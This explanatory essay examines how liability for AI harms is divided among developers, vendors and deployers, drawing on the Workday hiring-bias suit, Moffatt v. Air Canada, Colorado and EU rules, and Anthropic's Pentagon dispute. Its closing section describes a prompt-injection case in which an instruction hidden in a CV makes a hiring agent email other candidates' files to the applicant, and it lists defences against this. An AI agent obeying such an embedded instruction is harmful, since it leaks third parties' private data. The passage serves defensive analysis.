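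The developer is liable only if the employer used the tool in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed or agreed to. Colorado also exempts general chatbots if nobody marketed or configured them for important decisions and the usage policy forbids using them for such decisions. This exemption has the same weakness as the EU's exception, because it can protect a company even if everyone ignores its usage policy.

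### Can a vendor be liable for its customers' hiring?

Derek Mobley alleges that software from Workday, a large American supplier of HR systems, blocked him from more than 100 jobs (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*). Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has a disability, sued Workday in 2023 instead of the employers that had rejected him. Workday denies discrimination and says that its customers make the hiring decisions.

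American discrimination laws mainly bind employers, so Mobley needed a legal theory that would also cover Workday, a software vendor. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency but let him argue that it was the employers' agent. He had alleged that the software recommended some candidates and rejected others, which is work that employers traditionally do themselves. The EEOC supported the agent argument. According to *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), by the law firm Seyfarth, Lin allowed it partly to avoid loopholes in liability.

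In May 2025 she provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. They had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), a press release from the applicants' lawyers at Wiggins Childs. In January 2026 the judge said that evidence suggested the applicants' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel", Law360 reported.

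The applicants also made claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. In May 2026 Lin indicated that Workday would have to face these claims and that the Act might apply to class claims nationwide, according to *Workday likely must face employment discrimination claims on AI tools* (Swift, 2026). At a hearing in June, Workday argued that California's law didn't apply. The judge called this argument "odd" for a Californian company because it would apparently expose Workday to the laws of every state and many countries, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*.

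Lin's ruling later that month is the latest major step. According to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, she granted part of Workday's request to dismiss claims and refused the rest. She rejected Workday's argument that it couldn't be liable under California law if the employer wasn't, and held that an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own discrimination.

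The judge also allowed a disability discrimination claim about proxies such as employment gaps to proceed. The claim matters to employers with rules about career gaps, although nobody has yet proved that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

ASE, an employers' association, thinks the reading of California law may be a stretch and that the appeal court could overturn it. It is concerned that a Californian vendor could be liable for hiring in states where the employer is not subject to that law. This would be a strange result for the employer's competitors, but less so for the vendor, which chose how and where to build its product.

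The cheapest-preventer principle is a fairly strong argument for letting such cases go ahead. If the same software rejects someone at 100 employers, each employer sees only one rejection, while the vendor can compare results across all of them. But some rejections come from criteria the employer chose, such as a degree the job doesn't need. Vendors should be responsible for patterns their models add, and employers for the requirements they enter. Making the vendor liable for everything would give employers less reason to choose sensible requirements.

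### Air Canada and its chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the deployer tried to avoid responsibility. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow such refunds after travel. Moffatt applied for the reduction after his trip, and the airline refused.

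He took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In February 2024, the tribunal wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission".

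The tribunal held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. He won C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The decision doesn't bind other courts and the sum was tiny, but the reasoning is sensible. Air Canada wrote the fare policy, so it could have checked the chatbot's answers against it more easily than a software supplier or a grieving customer could. Moffatt didn't need to know who had built the chatbot, and if a supplier had sold the airline a faulty one, the airline could have tried to recover the money from the supplier afterwards.

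Together, the two cases suggest that courts may look at what a company did rather than what it calls itself. A vendor may be liable even if its customer made the final decision, and the customer can't escape liability by blaming the software.

### Contracts and indemnities

Companies can divide the remaining work by contract. Under the EU Act, the software firm and most of its suppliers, including the model company, must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the firm needs to comply. A useful contract would also settle who tests each update, how quickly each side reports a fault, and who answers applicants.

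An indemnity is a promise to cover another company's legal losses, and it can encourage good conduct if it has the right conditions. Since 2023, for instance, Microsoft has promised to defend commercial customers against copyright claims over the output of its Copilot products, provided they use its built-in safeguards. This gives customers a reason to leave the safeguards on and Microsoft a reason to make them work.

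Indemnities can also move the cost away from the company that could have prevented the harm. If a large employer makes a small software firm cover every discrimination claim, the employer has less reason to watch its own recruiters. A firm with $2 million in assets also can't keep a promise to pay $10 million. Colorado's new law therefore voids an indemnity that would protect a developer or deployer from the consequences of its own discrimination.

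The weaker party seldom gets to negotiate. For example, a software firm might want 60 days' notice before a model company replaces the model the firm uses, so that the firm can rerun its bias tests. But if the firm is one of 100,000 customers on standard terms, it will probably have to accept whatever notice the model company offers.

### Usage policies and the dispute with the Pentagon

A usage policy is a developer's list of what customers may not do with its product. It lets the developer limit harms it can foresee but can't prevent by changing the model. Enforcement is weak when the developer doesn't see what customers do or doesn't want to lose a large customer.

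In 2026, the US Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of people inside the United States, and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. In late February, after the company refused to drop the exceptions, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger national security.

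Anthropic sued, and on 26 March Judge Lin, who is also hearing the Workday case, temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April an appeal court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a different law while it considered Anthropic's challenge.

The Department argued that elected officials and the law should decide how the armed forces use what they buy. A commander can't easily plan an operation around software whose supplier might object halfway through. Officials also said they had no interest in illegal surveillance or in weapons without human involvement. Anthropic replied that current models weren't reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. It also argued that the law didn't yet account for AI's ability to build a detailed picture of almost anyone's life from data the government can lawfully buy.

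Anthropic's case is stronger on weapons than on surveillance if we ask who knows most about the danger. A developer knows better than its customer how often its model makes mistakes, so a limit based on reliability is close to an ordinary safety warning. How much surveillance a democracy should allow is a political question, and Anthropic has no special authority to answer it. But the company is entitled to decide what it sells. The Department could have bought from someone else, and OpenAI agreed terms with it almost immediately. Calling Anthropic a security risk went much further than ending a contract, and other suppliers may now hesitate to insist on limits.

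OpenAI's quick agreement also shows that one developer's usage policy can prevent little when the customer has alternatives. If the public wants a firm limit on either use, legislators will have to set it.

### Microsoft writes rules for itself as a customer

Large technology companies both sell AI and use a lot of it. Microsoft's rebuilt Responsible AI Standard now covers deployment as well as development, and has a Deployer Chapter for the AI the company uses in its own work. The rules also apply to other companies' applications. Microsoft says it also tries to learn systematically from deployments and users' experiences.

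Developing and deploying an AI system require different checks, so it makes sense to cover them in separate chapters. The team that builds a customer-service agent can test whether it follows instructions, but the team that puts it on the company's website has to decide which questions it may answer, when to transfer a customer to a person, and how many wrong answers to tolerate. If one team does both jobs, it can easily assume that a good test result settles those deployment decisions too.

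When Microsoft deploys its own products, it can question the developers directly, which most deployers cannot do. An employer with 80 staff could copy the practice of separate deployment checks, but it would have to get its answers from a supplier.

### Duties without evidence

The most serious objection to these divisions of duty is that the company with the legal duty often lacks the evidence it needs to fulfil it. Suppose the CV tool gives an applicant 41 points in March, and the employer rejects her. In June she asks why, but the employer's log shows only her CV and the score. Since March, the software firm has rewritten the instructions it sends to the model, and the model company has replaced the model. The same CV now scores 58, and nobody can tell whether 41 was a mistake.

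Jankov and Piernot describe this kind of failure in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026). Companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the instructions, the documents it retrieved or the cut-off that shaped the result. They argue that the EU's rules are becoming clearer about who has the duty, but the evidence remains scattered among several companies.

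Cobbe, Veale and Singh made a broader version of this argument in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023). They use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company can't see who else contributes to a system. The employer knows the software firm but perhaps not the model company, and almost certainly not the people who labelled the model's training data. Developers face the same limit, since the model company may never learn that its model is rejecting nurses.

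Widder and Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* and found that many considered the questions in responsible AI guidelines outside their power or their job. Engineers build systems from modules so they don't have to think about everything at once, and they can easily leave ethical questions to whoever works before or after them. A precise legal list of duties could make this worse, because an engineer can tick off her own items and ignore the rest.

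These criticisms are right about the problem, but they don't show that the duties are assigned to the wrong party. If the employer had no duty to explain its decisions, it would have even less reason to demand better records from its supplier. It makes more sense to give the employer the evidence it needs to explain them. The cheapest-preventer principle suggests that the software firm should keep that evidence, because it can automatically save the model version, instructions and cut-off for each score at almost no cost. The employer would have to reconstruct them months later, if it could at all.

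Legislators have begun to require some record-keeping. Colorado requires developers and deployers to keep proof of their compliance for at least three years, which for developers includes version numbers and lists of changes. The EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs looks short by comparison. A job applicant may take longer than that to suspect a pattern, especially if several employers have to reject her first. The Product Liability Directive instead makes missing evidence a risk for the defendant, because a court can presume a defect if the company fails to hand over relevant evidence.

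Widder and Nafus want engineers to start from the relationships they have, instead of pretending to oversee the whole chain. An engineer at the software firm can't investigate every data labeller, but she could spend a few days visiting three employers and watching how recruiters use the scores. She might learn that they never read CVs scored below 60, which she wouldn't have found in any document.

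### What AI agents change

An AI agent makes the division of duties harder because it acts as well as giving answers. Suppose an applicant hides an instruction in his CV that tells the employer's agent to email him the other candidates' files. The agent obeys. He is to blame, but three companies could have stopped him:

| Company | What it could have done | Why this may not be enough |
|---|---|---|
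| Model company | Train the model to ignore instructions inside documents | Attackers keep finding new wording |
| Agent's developer | Require approval before files go to an outside address | Recruiters may approve without looking |
| Employer | Deny the agent access to files it doesn't need for the task | It may need those files to compare candidates |

No single company can prevent these attacks most cheaply, because each of the three measures is inexpensive and each sometimes fails. If each measure stopped 90% of attacks and their failures were unrelated, only one attack in 1,000 would get past all three. In practice failures often happen together, so more attacks would get through, but giving the whole duty to one company would still be a mistake.

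The employer's decisions about access matter more with an agent than with a tool that only produces scores. Microsoft offers its customers some ways to control agents. Its Entra Agent ID gives each agent a verifiable identity, and its Agent Control Specification sets out which tools and data an agent may use and when it needs approval. Administrators can block an agent, and a record of its actions helps them see when to step in. These controls also produce some of the evidence that the employer in the last example lacked, but only if someone switches them on and keeps the records.

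Agents also make it easier to change a system's purpose. With ordinary software, a company usually has to buy a hiring tool before it can use one. With a general office agent, a recruiter can type "pick the best thirty of these applicants", and the employer may have become the provider of a high-risk system without any manager knowing. The employer can forbid this, but to enforce the ban it would have to notice every such request. The developer could protect every customer at once by making the agent recognise requests to rank job applicants and either warn the user or refuse.
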